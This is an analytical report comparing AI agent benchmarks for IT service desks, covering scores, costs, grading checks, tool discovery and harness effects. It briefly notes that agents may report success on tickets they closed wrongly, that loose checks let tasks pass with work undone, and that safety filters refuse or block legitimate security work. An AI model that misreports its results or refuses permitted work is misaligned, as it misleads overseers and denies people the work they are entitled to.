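Opus's scores rise less regularly from one setting to the next. Medium scores no higher than low, high scores about seven points more than medium, and max costs 71 cents more than high for the same score. Opus 5 also has an xhigh setting, which the makers didn't include. If it lies between high and max, including it is unlikely to change much, since those two scored the same.

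GLM scored slightly lower at xhigh than at high, by less than a point, even though it wrote about 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per trial, up from 21,900. At high, GLM wrote slightly more than Opus and scored less than half as much. Sol wrote only 12,200 tokens per trial at xhigh. The amount a model writes is a poor guide to how its score will compare with another model's.

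Opus 5 wrote 21,400 tokens in an average trial at high. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens, so writing accounts for about $0.54 of the $1.75 cost. Most of the remaining $1.21 presumably paid for reading, because an agent's harness usually sends the model the whole history of the run at each step, including every record that the company's systems have returned. Sol writes less with thinking off than at low but costs 6 cents more, perhaps because it takes more steps and rereads more.

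### Cost per solved task

The cost per solved task is the average cost of a trial divided by the pass rate. The last column of the next table also includes $20 of the company's staff time for each failed ticket, an amount chosen only for illustration.

| Model and thinking level | Cost per trial | Cost per solved task | Average cost per ticket if a failure costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | $1.53 | $3.91 | $13.71 |
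| Claude Opus 5, high | $1.75 | $3.80 | $12.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, xhigh | $0.72 | $2.45 | $14.83 |
| Grok 4.5, high | $0.71 | $1.56 | $11.63 |
| GLM-5.2, high | $0.26 | $1.31 | $16.30 |
| Grok 4.5, low | $0.30 | $1.01 | $14.37 |

Grok at low thinking has the lowest cost per solved task of the 19 entries, but it fails about 70% of tickets. Cost per solved task includes only the model's fees for those failures, although a technician then has to find out what the agent did, undo any damage and do the job. If each failure adds $20, GLM goes from the second cheapest in the table to the most expensive.

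The order depends on the assumed $20 cost of a failure, but some comparisons hold over a wide range. Grok at high thinking becomes cheaper than Grok at low once a failure costs more than about $2.60, or a few minutes of a technician's time. Opus in Claude Code is worth its extra dollar over Grok only if a failure costs more than about $150 and the 0.7-point gap between them is real. Opus compares better if it did score 50.56% in Pi at high thinking. Atomicwork reports that Opus also cost less in Pi, so each solved task would have cost under $3.46, and the failure cost above which Opus overtakes Grok would be at most about $20.

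These sums hold only if the company notices every failure. An agent that closes a ticket wrongly may report success, so someone has to check the tickets reported as successful too, and an intruder left in the network could cost far more than any figure in the table. The leaderboard also has no column for time to resolution, which the makers name alongside accuracy and cost as one of three things a service desk has to optimise.

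### Strong models that the makers didn't test

Claude Fable 5 is the most obvious model missing from the scores. On 1 July, six weeks before the makers announced ITSMBench, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had restored worldwide access to the model after US export controls interrupted it.

The results include no Google models, although Gemini 3.5 Flash was available by early July and Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in July's Gemini Drop* (2026) lists Gemini 3.6 Flash as available by the end of that month. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) covered the release of Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, the day after the announcement, so the makers can't be blamed for leaving that model out.

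These gaps matter because Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash held the top two places on the nearest comparable test. In July, before Opus 5 was out, they scored 51% and 50% on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent run of ServiceNow's benchmark.

Fable 5 might not have raised the top score by much, though. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on the day Opus 5 came out that Opus 5 was ahead of Fable 5 at the top of Artificial Analysis's general leaderboard. In a test of programming tasks by the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), Opus 5 completed 58 of 63 runs and Fable 5 completed 57. Fable 5 also has stricter safeguards against hacking, which could interfere with legitimate security work. Anthropic expected the equivalent safeguards on Opus 5 to trigger about 85% less often. It is harder to guess how the Gemini models would have done.

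Among the cheaper models, ITSMBench tested GLM-5.2 but not DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, Artificial Analysis measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 40% for about one cent per task and GLM-5.2 at 43% for ten cents. Those scores may not carry over to ITSMBench, which has different tasks and requires agents to find their own tools. But the price gap is so large that the cheapest model on the leaderboard may not have been the cheapest useful model available in August.

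## Do other tests agree, and have newer models done better?

The closest test to ITSMBench is EnterpriseOps-Gym, which ServiceNow's researchers published in March 2026, five months before ITSMBench. Its best score is also about 50% and has barely changed since July, although much stronger models have come out since then. Two other tests have top scores of 56% and 99%, but their tasks are different and they measure success differently.

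### EnterpriseOps-Gym

EnterpriseOps-Gym has 1,150 tasks, about thirteen times as many as ITSMBench, but they cover office work in general. ITSM is one of eight domains, alongside customer service, human resources, email, calendars, team workspaces, file storage, and a "hybrid" group whose tasks cross several systems. The simulated company has 512 tools and 164 database tables. More than 160 people worked on the set, and Malay and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking each task at about $100.

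In one of their examples, an agent has to look at a customer's support case about Windows Server 2022, attach the right help article if it is missing, and email the customer a proposed solution. Under company policy, an article that came from an automated search must carry the label "suggested". The case record doesn't contain the customer's email address, so the agent has to trace it through two other sets of records. The agent used the wrong label, never found the address, and failed both checks.

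The average task has 5.3 checks, and the most complicated has 44. As in ITSMBench, the checks are code that inspects the final databases, and an agent has to pass all of them. The people who wrote the tasks needed about nine steps on average to complete one, and 34 for the longest. Agents normally receive exactly the tools a task needs (the oracle-tool setting), so they don't have to search for the right endpoint.

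The first results come from models that are now several generations old. Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall, with 37.4%. ITSM was the hardest domain. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score there, with 28.5%, while Opus 4.5 scored 23.8%. The commercial models did worse on longer tasks, averaging roughly 35% on tasks that take a person four steps and under 20% on those that take 16.

### Independent runs of the same tasks

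In July, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, used its own harness to test 28 models on 1,117 of the 1,150 tasks. Of the 33 tasks it left out, 30 were ones that ServiceNow had made impossible on purpose. Claude Fable 5 came first with 51%.

Fable 5 also passed 79% of the individual checks, including every check in the 51% of tasks it completed. If all tasks had the same number of checks, it passed about 57% of the checks in the tasks it failed. On average, then, it missed more than one detail in a failed task. An agent that failed this way on a service desk would leave a technician with a good part of the job to finish.

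Artificial Analysis named HR and ITSM as the hardest domains, with 26% and 28%, but didn't say whose scores these were. Next to the best scores from March, they look odd:

| Domain | Best score in March | Best model in March | Figure given in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| File storage | 52.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% |
| Email | 51.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 (tied) | 58% |
| Team workspaces | 51.0% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – |
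| Calendars | 43.2% | Claude Opus 4.5 | – |
| Customer service | 36.4% | GPT-5 | – |
| HR | 32.1% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% |
| Hybrid | 30.7% | Claude Opus 4.5 | – |
| ITSM | 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 28% |

The 28% is most likely an average over many models, probably all 28. If the July figures were the best scores, HR would have become harder for AI while the overall record rose by almost 14 points. They can't plausibly be Fable 5's own scores either. With the eight domains weighted equally, Fable 5 would have needed to average 61% in the four domains without a July figure to reach 51% overall. That is higher than the 58% for email, one of the easiest domains, and two of the four were among the hardest in March.

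The 28% ITSM score from July is an average, so the best model presumably scored higher. It isn't directly comparable with ITSMBench's 50.56%, which is a maximum. Comparing it with the 28.5% from March would also wrongly suggest that models made no progress on ITSM in those four months.

The two benchmarks agree less about individual models than about the top score. GLM-5.2 finished eight points behind the leader in Artificial Analysis's runs, but 26 points behind on ITSMBench's leaderboard. Grok 4.5 nearly tied for first place on ITSMBench, but Artificial Analysis found that it underperformed because it sometimes got stuck calling the same tools repeatedly. It averaged 17.4 turns per task, against 6.5 for Fable 5. These disagreements may be due partly to different harnesses and thinking levels, and partly to the fact that only ITSMBench makes agents find their own tools.

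### Can a task pass with the work unfinished?

According to Malay and colleagues, an agent passes a task in EnterpriseOps-Gym only if it meets all of the task's conditions. In the Windows Server example, the wrong label on one attachment was enough to fail the task. This published rule is stricter than Atomicwork's objection implies, which is that an agent can pass by meeting the main goal without breaking anything major, even if much of the work is undone.

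But a rule that every check must pass is only as strict as the checks. In a sample task that Artificial Analysis published, an agent prepares for an external audit. It has to:

- create a copy-protected folder and star it;
- put four documents in it, including financial records with specified revenue figures;
- give two auditors view-only access that expires on 28 February;
- mark two IT incidents as resolved, with a note that they are ready for audit;
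- delete an obsolete budget report.

Artificial Analysis describes five checks: both incidents are resolved, the folder exists, it holds exactly four files, and the auditors have permission to view it. The four files could apparently contain anything. None of the checks covers the star or the deletion, so an agent could pass without deleting the old budget report.

Atomicwork is therefore wrong about the rule but has a point about its effect, at least in this task. One example can't show how common such gaps are, and Atomicwork gives no count. ITSMBench has about two to six times as many checks per task, which should catch more omissions, though it could still miss some.

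Atomicwork's other two objections are accurate. EnterpriseOps-Gym gives models the tools and runs every model in the same harness. But the shared harness also lets readers compare models under equal conditions, and Atomicwork used Pi as the shared harness for its own ranking.

### ITBench: finding the fault without fixing it

IBM's ITBench is older than ITSMBench and covers work further from the service desk, close to what Atomicwork calls L3. In its first tests, in 2025, Jha and colleagues found that agents solved 11.4% of the problems in keeping services running, 25.2% of the security problems and 25.8% of the cost-control problems.

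The version with current scores covers only the first of these areas. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes 59 tasks about Kubernetes, a system that runs a company's applications across many servers. The agent receives a snapshot of an incident, with alerts, logs and a map of which services depend on which. It has up to 100 turns to search these files and then submits a list of the components that caused the incident. In one public task, users can't reach a shop's front page. The alerts show when the trouble began, the logs show that the problem is in traffic into the front end, and the configuration files contain the correct answer, a network rule that blocks every port.

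The scoring method is called "average precision at full recall". An agent scores zero if it misses any true cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct. If there is only one true cause, an agent that names just that cause scores 1. Adding one wrong component lowers the score to 0.5, and adding three instead lowers it to 0.25.

On 28 November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The best score in May was 47%, from Claude Opus 4.7.

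Sol's 56.2% is an average score, not the share of incidents it solved. No attempt can score more than 1, so Sol must have found all the causes in at least 56.2% of its attempts. It may have found them far more often but lost points for also naming wrong suspects. A list of two suspects, one of them right, earns only half a point, though an engineer might be happy with it. However, Sol didn't have to repair anything, while much of the work on ITSMBench comes after the diagnosis.

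Longer investigations didn't reliably lead to higher scores in the May runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms of the fault to their lists.

### The claim to be first

On its benchmark page, Atomicwork calls ITSMBench the first benchmark of frontier AI in the whole ITSM domain, a broader claim than the one in its announcement.

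The broader claim is wrong. EnterpriseOps-Gym already had an ITSM domain with 93 tools, the most of any of its domains, and Malay and colleagues published separate ITSM scores for frontier models in March. Atomicwork discusses this work on the same page. Malay and colleagues also list earlier related benchmarks, including WorkArena, which in 2024 tested agents on 33 kinds of task inside ServiceNow's own software, and its successor WorkArena++, with 682.

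ITSMBench may well be the first test that is devoted to the service desk, from the employee's complaint to the closed ticket, and that also makes agents find their own tools and compares harnesses. This narrower claim would be easier to defend, because none of these earlier tests combines all three features. Vibrant Labs' benchmark of the same name is also devoted to the service desk, however.

Claims to be first are common in this field. The headline of Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark for agentic enterprise IT tasks, but EnterpriseOps-Gym came out two months earlier and the original ITBench a year earlier. The text below the headline describes ITBench-AA only as the first in a new series.

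### A test that models nearly complete

Scores are far higher on PINNACLE, a benchmark from the analysis firm Signal65. Signal65 (2026) launched it at the end of August with results for 44 model configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, and *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE* (Shrout, 2026) reported that it completed 276 of 280 agentic jobs, or 98.6%. The grading is as strict as in the other tests. Code checks the output, and partly completed jobs get no credit.

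The model is newer than any on ITSMBench's leaderboard, but that explains little of the gap. Claude Opus 5 was run on both tests. Shrout's percentages for it work out to 266 of 280 jobs, or 95%, but it scored only 46% on ITSMBench's leaderboard. The difference must therefore lie mostly in the tasks and in how each test runs and grades them.

Length is not the reason, since PINNACLE's jobs run for dozens of rounds of tool use, and some for more than 80. Untidy data doesn't seem to be the reason either. In 120 of the 280 jobs, the company's data contains duplicates, contradictions and half-finished migrations. Fable 5.1 completed 96.7% of these jobs. Opus 5 completed 98.3% of them, compared with 92.5% of the jobs with clean data.

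A more likely reason is what the agent has to produce. *Measuring Correct Work* (Shrout and Roig, 2026) describes agents that read policy documents, apply the rules in them, query databases and write deliverables for someone else to use. A program generates each environment together with its answer key, so the right answer has to follow from the data and the rules. Calculating which invoices break a spending policy is work of this kind. On ITSMBench, nobody tells the agent which rule matters or how many systems the problem involves, and the agent has to change those systems without damaging anything or falling into the task's trap.

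Many jobs in an IT department resemble the tasks in PINNACLE. An agent that checks a list of software licences against company policy would probably score closer to 98% than to 50%. The results suggest that a manager should care more about whether the agent already has the rules and the evidence than about whether the job is long.

Shrout warns that a score of 98.6% doesn't mean the problem is solved. Real workflows chain several jobs together, and he estimates that Fable 5.1 would still fail about one in ten IT workflows, assuming five steps each. But chaining alone can't explain ITSMBench's scores, because Opus 5 would have to chain about 15 PINNACLE jobs before its success rate fell to 46%. Shrout also ran Fable 5.1 only once, the day after its release, so a difference of a few points between two leading models on PINNACLE means little.

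### What has changed since August

ITSMBench can't yet show whether newer models do better. On 27 September its leaderboard listed no model newer than Opus 5, although Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were already out. There seem to be no published ITSMBench scores for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

Models have improved a great deal by general measures. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gave Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, a score of 156.3, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. In the September version of its own index, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53, ahead of Opus 5 at 51 and Fable 5 at 50.

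None of this shows in the top three on EnterpriseOps-Gym. On 2 December, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* page still had Fable 5 in first place with 51.1%, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50.1%. With 1,117 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the three are statistically tied. Artificial Analysis had run GPT-6.2 Astra by then, at least at low and medium thinking, and neither run made the top three. Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 are not in the top three either, perhaps only because nobody has run them.

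The results on ITBench-AA are similar. GPT-6 Astra scores six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the general index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But Sol leads ITBench-AA with 56.2%, while GPT-6 Astra ranks below third place, so it scored at most 52.5%. Both ran at the maximum thinking level. A four-point gap on 59 tasks could be chance, but a clear improvement should have been visible. GPT-6 Astra also took fewer turns than any other model, 12.9 on average, so it may have stopped investigating too early.

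### Why the top score has stayed near 51%

Scores are surely low partly because the work is hard. ITSM and HR tasks depend on company rules that an agent has to find and follow at every step, and one mistake fails the task. Difficulty explains less well why the top score, which rose from 37.4% in March to 51% in July (though in a different harness), has since risen by at most a fraction of a point. If the tasks are hard but fair, models should gradually complete more of them as they improve. That happened on PINNACLE, where Opus 5 failed 14 jobs and Fable 5.1 failed four.

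Faulty or ambiguous checks would produce this kind of standstill, because a stronger model is no better at guessing what a faulty check will accept. Malay and colleagues gave every task a single correct final state, so if an instruction has two sensible readings, an agent that follows the one the check doesn't accept will fail. In the audit task, an agent that added a helpful fifth file, such as an index of the other four, would score zero.

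The team's selection method could also have raised the share of such faults. The team ran draft tasks on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and dropped the trivial tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have faulty checks that no model can pass, and the team drops 60% of the sound drafts as too easy. The faulty drafts then make up 50 of the remaining 430, or 12% instead of 5%. But the team presumably repaired many of the faults, since it used the same runs to look for wrong definitions, missing tools and bad data, and human reviewers checked every task afterwards.

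How many remain is unknown, because no outsider seems to have published an audit of the tasks. Turing's *Powering ServiceNow’s EnterpriseOps-Gym* describes reviewing the tasks and checking that each was solvable, but Turing is the contractor that wrote them. Artificial Analysis changed the harness but still checked the final databases, as ServiceNow did, so its runs confirm the scores without testing whether the checks are right. In the original paper, even with a correct plan written by a person, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 33.3% of the ITSM tasks, compared with 55.7% in customer service. That result is a little suspicious. Either the steps are unusually difficult in ITSM, or some checks require details that the plan doesn't mention.

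Faulty checks are very unlikely to explain all of the 49% of tasks that the top-scoring agent fails. Nearly half the tasks would have to be broken, and the people who wrote them would probably have noticed, because they carried out every solution by hand.

Settings are a third possibility, and probably an important one for GPT-6.2 Astra. At low thinking it wrote 391,000 tokens on the whole test, the fewest of any model. If the test still has 1,117 tasks, that is about 350 tokens per task, enough for the tool calls and little else. At medium it wrote about 420 per task. The entry with the fewest tokens on ITSMBench's leaderboard wrote 3,200 per trial. A higher setting might well put GPT-6.2 Astra in first place. But thinking levels can't explain everything, since Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 50.4% at medium, and GPT-6 Astra scored below its predecessor on ITBench-AA at the maximum.

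Some of the leading score of 51.1% on EnterpriseOps-Gym could belong to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 44% on its own. Artificial Analysis lists the leading entry as Fable 5 with a "fallback" to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refuses to answer when its safety filter flags a request, and the tester can either count a failure or pass the request to the older model. Artificial Analysis used the fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, but the rate on EnterpriseOps-Gym may be different.

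The standstill probably has all three causes, and the published scores can't separate them. A useful first step would be to compare the final databases from tasks that every leading model fails. If several models independently reach the same "wrong" result, the check is probably faulty. If their results differ, the task is probably just hard.

Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra at a high thinking level would probably beat 50.56% on ITSMBench, but the EnterpriseOps-Gym results make it unsafe to assume a large gain. Testing this would be cheap because the tasks are open source. Five attempts at all 89 tasks cost about $780 with Opus 5 at high thinking. Fable 5.1's list prices are twice as high, so it would cost roughly $1,600 if it used as many tokens.

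## Is the obstacle finding the right tools or finishing the job?

The obstacle depends on the model, according to Atomicwork's announcement. Grok 4.5 had the highest rate of tool discovery, or finding the systems and endpoints a task needs, at 83.0%, but the company said it ranked "near the bottom" on finishing the job. Opus 5 had the lowest discovery rate, at 70.2%, but the highest completion rate once it had the right tools, at 63.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol came between the two on both measures.

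A better catalogue or a shorter list of tools can help if agents mostly fail to find the right ones, but it won't help much if they mostly fail after finding them. Evidence from other tests suggests that failure after finding the tools is the bigger problem. The two problems overlap, though, because an agent has to work out what a job involves before it can look for the right tools.

### What counts as finding the tools?

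Neither the announcement nor the text of Atomicwork's benchmark page defines discovery. The 83.0% could be the share of trials in which Grok found every endpoint it needed, or the average share of needed endpoints it found.

The average share of needed tools that a search finds can be much higher than the share of searches that find every needed tool. Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to find an issue in a tracking program and then edit it. With only the editing tool, the agent fails the task. Arcade, a company that runs tool calls for other companies' agents, tested its own search system on a public test of 7,961 searches. The top ten results included 55.2% of the needed tools on average, but the complete set for only 45.2% of searches.

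On the simplest reading of Atomicwork's figures, discovery is the share of trials in which a model found all the right tools, and completion is the share of those trials it passed. This reading also assumes that no model passes without the right tools, so a model's score should be its discovery rate multiplied by its completion rate. For Opus, that gives 0.702 × 0.635 = 44.6%, about six points below the announced 50.56%.

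On this reading, a model's completion rate is its score divided by its discovery rate. The last three models' discovery rates are unpublished but should lie between those of Opus and Grok.

| Model at high thinking | Score | Discovery rate | Implied completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, if it scored the announced best | 50.56% | 70.2% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 46.07% | 70.2% | 66% |
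| Grok 4.5 | 45.39% | 83.0% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.51% | 70–83% | 43–51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.49% | 70–83% | 30–35% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.78% | 70–83% | 24–28% |

On this reading, Grok is the second-best finisher of the five models rather than one of the worst. Its score also ranks third among the leaderboard's 19 entries, behind two Opus entries. A difference in harness can't explain the conflict, because Grok's leaderboard score and Atomicwork's rankings both come from Pi at high thinking.

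### What could reconcile the figures?

Atomicwork may have combined figures from different runs. Opus's two rates could come from Claude Code and the headline score from Pi. The announcement lists GLM's cost as $0.25 per trial, but the leaderboard lists $0.26 for what should be the same set-up. The difference hints at more than one batch of runs, though it could be rounding. If Grok's rank on finishing came from its runs at low thinking, where it scored 29.66%, its completion rate would be about 36%, below Sol's.

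Agents may also pass without using the tools counted as right. The benchmark's makers may have counted an endpoint as right only if their own solution uses it. An agent that took another valid route would then pass the task but fail at discovery. To reach 50.56%, Opus would have had to pass about 20% of the trials in which it missed the listed tools. That is plausible for Opus, but it doesn't mean Grok is bad at finishing tasks.

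If discovery instead means the average share of tools found, the figures fit even less well. The share of trials in which a model found every tool can't be higher than the average share of tools it found. So Opus could score at most 44.6%, unless it sometimes passed without the full set, and Grok's completion rate would have to be at least 55%.

A fourth possibility is that the makers ran a separate test in which they gave each model the tools, as in EnterpriseOps-Gym. The 63.5% would then be Opus's score on all the tasks in that test, and multiplying it by the discovery rate would make no sense. Grok would probably gain less from this than the others, since it already finds most tools by itself. If it rose from 45% to 48% while Sol rose from 36% to 50%, Grok would be third of the four models in the announcement, which a press release writer might call "near the bottom". This explanation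 fits the published figures best, but Atomicwork doesn't describe any such test.

The published material isn't enough to tell which of these is right. The overall score matters more for choosing a model, and Grok's is good.

### Extra tools and better plans

Malay and colleagues tested finding the right tools and finishing the job separately on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where agents normally receive exactly the tools they need. First, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an extra 5, 10 or 15 tools that looked relevant to the task but weren't needed. Its completion rate rose by 0.07, 2.35 and 0.64 percentage points, respectively, probably by chance. The model also wrote 4–9% more tokens, perhaps because it spent longer choosing tools.

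They then gave step-by-step plans to three weaker models. Plans written by people raised completion by 14 to 35 points across customer service, HR and ITSM. The gains were smallest in ITSM:

| Model | ITSM tasks completed without a plan | With a plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With a human plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 12.2% | 18.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.7% | 11.7% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.6% | 12.2% | 23.3% |

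Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three, did better with a human plan than Qwen3-30B did. Malay and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more likely to depart from a plan, while smaller ones follow it literally.

They conclude that the main obstacle is planning and following company policy, not finding the right tools. The experiment does show that agents with the right tools often can't work out what to do with them. But the author of a human plan has also worked through the task in the simulated company and tied each action to a policy and a tool. For the Windows Server case described earlier, such a plan would presumably specify the label "suggested" and where to look for the customer's address. For Nadia Rahman's malware alert, it might reveal that a colleague's laptop is infected too. Part of the 14 to 35 points therefore comes from investigation that the plan's author has already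 done.

### Why a short list differs from 2,000 endpoints

In the experiment with extra tools, every tool the agent needed was still on the list, so the agent only had to recognise it. An agent that searches a catalogue has to think of a tool before it can look for it, so the experiment doesn't show that discovery is easy.

An agent can also infer part of what a job involves from a short list of tools. In one HR task, an agent had to close an employee's case but never called the tool that updates cases. Malay and colleagues call that tool's presence on the list "a planning signal". If an agent handling Rahman's alert sees a tool for deleting an email from every mailbox, it may consider whether anyone else received the false invoice. An agent that has to search for tools will find that one only if it already suspects there were other recipients.

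Companies can't solve this by listing every tool for the model. Arcade's catalogue has about 8,200 tools, and their descriptions total 1.76 million tokens, more than any model that Partee and colleagues evaluated can take in at once. At the same average length per tool, descriptions of ITSMBench's 2,000 endpoints would take about 430,000 tokens, and a harness would usually resend them at every step.

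Failed searches can matter a great deal in larger tool catalogues. In *LiveMCPBench*, Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave agents 95 everyday tasks and 527 tools to search, and found that retrieval errors caused nearly half of all failures. However, the agents used 2025 models. A small separate model also ranked the tools and returned only five at a time, so some of the errors may have come from the search engine rather than the agents.

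Partee and colleagues came closer to separating the search engine's failures from the agent's. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on office workflows with either a list of 100 tools or a search over the same 100. It completed 273 of 327 sessions with the list and 276 with the search. The first search returned every necessary tool in 304 sessions. In the rest, it missed 24 calls that the workflows required. Poor ranking explained only one of these, and in nearly all the others, the agent hadn't asked for what it needed. Arcade was testing its own product, and 100 tools is a small catalogue, but the result suggests that many failures to find tools come from poor planning by the agent.

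The closest experiment to ITSMBench comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. In *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), agents search about 500 endpoints across 47 simulated applications and pass a task only if they satisfy every check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6% of the tasks this way. It completed 12.8% when it searched Zapier's simpler tools instead of raw endpoints, and 14.3% when it received only the tools it needed. Removing the search thus added 1.5 points, but the model still failed about 86% of the tasks.

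Shepard and Salimans also wrote hint sheets that name the endpoints to call and give clues about the inputs without stating them. With these sheets, even small models scored around 80–100%. As in EnterpriseOps-Gym, instructions helped far more than tools did.

Those models are now several generations old. In early December, the best scores on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* were 43.33% in HR, 46% in support and 68% in both marketing and operations, even though agents still had to find their own endpoints. GPT-6.2 Astra led in HR, and Gemini 4 models led in every other domain. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* uses a more lenient measure, the share of objectives completed without breaking a rule, on which Gemini 4 Neon scores 79.3%. The newest models are clearly much better at the combined job of finding the tools and finishing the task. The relative difficulty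 of the two parts may have changed, but this is hard to check because there seem to be no published runs that give these models only the necessary tools.

A short list can also leave out a tool the job needs. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks in ServiceNow's software. With a ready-made set of 83 tools, the models completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of the tasks, often because no tool covered the required action. When the same models wrote their own calls to ServiceNow's programming interface, they completed between 73.6% and 79.1%. In EnterpriseOps-Gym, the list always includes every tool the task needs. On a real service desk, somebody has to choose the tools, and omitting a necessary one could do more harm than making the agent search a long list.

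### Would a finder and a finisher do better together?

Atomicwork proposes pairing a "finder" model with a "finisher" model, but it reports no test of this. The company also sells teams of agents, so the idea suits its business.

ITSMBench's own figures suggest that pairing Grok with Opus would bring a modest gain. If Grok found the tools 83.0% of the time and Opus then completed 63.5% of those tasks, the pair would score 52.7%, only two points above the announced best. If Opus's true completion rate is 72%, as a score of 50.56% implies, the pair would reach about 60%.

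Both estimates assume that Opus would do as well on the tasks where it can't find the tools as on the others. It probably wouldn't, because those tasks are likely to be harder. If Opus missed the tools because it misunderstood the ticket, a list of endpoints from Grok wouldn't fix that. Grok would also have to pass on its findings about the problem.

Malay and colleagues tested two ways of dividing the work, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. In one, a planner wrote a plan and an executor carried it out. In the other, the system also split the task into parts and gave each to a separate agent.

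| Set-up | Customer service | ITSM | HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Planner and executor | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| Planner and a separate agent for each part | 16.2% | 20.0% | 18.5% |

With roughly 180 ITSM tasks, each ITSM score has a standard error of about three points, so neither gain there is certain. The planner helped more clearly in the other two domains. Splitting the task removed those gains, and Malay and colleagues attribute this to the way each step depends on what earlier steps changed. Service desk steps often depend on each other in this way. For example, an agent shouldn't close a malware alert until it knows another agent has contained the threat.

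Pairing different models is closer to Atomicwork's idea. In ITSM, Claude's plans raised the three weaker models' scores by 5.0 to 6.6 points. But the best of these pairs, Kimi-K2 with a plan from Claude, scored 18.1%, about the same as Claude alone. Such a pair might still save money, since the cheaper model carries out the plan.

The best support for mixing models comes from *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites. On 158 hard tasks, pairs of different models generally did better than one model in both roles. However, the three models tested were small and are now old, and one of the best results came from Gemini 2.5 Flash paired with itself.

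A handover also creates new ways to fail. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an executor may depart from a good plan or follow a bad one. In its tests on four benchmarks, the best planning style varied with the environment and the model, so a pair that works well on access requests might do badly on network faults.

Another way to combine models is to give each whole ticket to the model most likely to solve it. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same score but solved largely different tasks. Gemini failed 71% of the tasks Opus passed. Picking the right model for every ticket would have scored about 17%, while neither model reached 10% alone. Part of the difference in which tasks they solved must be luck, because each score comes from a single run.

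Zapier lists one newer result that combines two models, a score of 31.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 as its fallback. This shows little about whether the models have complementary strengths, since Opus was used only after refusals, and the best single model in every domain scored higher.

The best overall score on AutomationBench in April was 9.9%. Newer models have since improved on that by far more than pairing added in any of these experiments. A company that wants a better service desk agent should probably try a newer model before building a pair.

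## How much of a score belongs to the harness?

A company can also keep its model and change the harness. On ITSMBench, Claude Opus 5 scored up to seven points higher in one harness than in another, while the GPT models' scores barely changed. Gaps of a few points are common in other tests too, and much larger ones can occur when a harness doesn't fit the systems it connects to.

### How the same model can get a different score

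At every step, a harness sends the model a block of standing instructions and tool descriptions. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this block at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, all harnesses for coding agents. Long instructions can tell a model to check its work, but they add to the cost of each step and may lead the model to apply programming practices to a job such as restoring a login.

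Tool descriptions affect the requests that a model sends. If a description lists ten fields and the job needs three, the model may send the other seven blank, and some servers reject any request with blank fields. One harness may remove the blank fields before the request reaches the server, while another passes them on.

A long job can also produce more text than a model can take in at once. Claude Code and OpenCode then shorten the history of the run, but Mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so the run ends. Liu and Han saw this in 11 of 45 trials with a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, while the other two harnesses lost at most one trial each. Most of the 11 were on tasks that the model also failed in the other harnesses.

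Harnesses also differ in how they handle a response that reaches its maximum length. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 trials with Qwen3.8-27B ended on a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed. On that set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses. Raising the maximum length recovered only six or seven tasks per run, so the cut-offs probably explain only part of the gap.

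A step limit can also end a run too early, as Vibrant Labs found with its original limit. Some harnesses also set or adjust a model's reasoning effort themselves, in ways an evaluator can't correct, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal Bench* page.

### What ITSMBench found

The benchmark's three harnesses were all built for programming:

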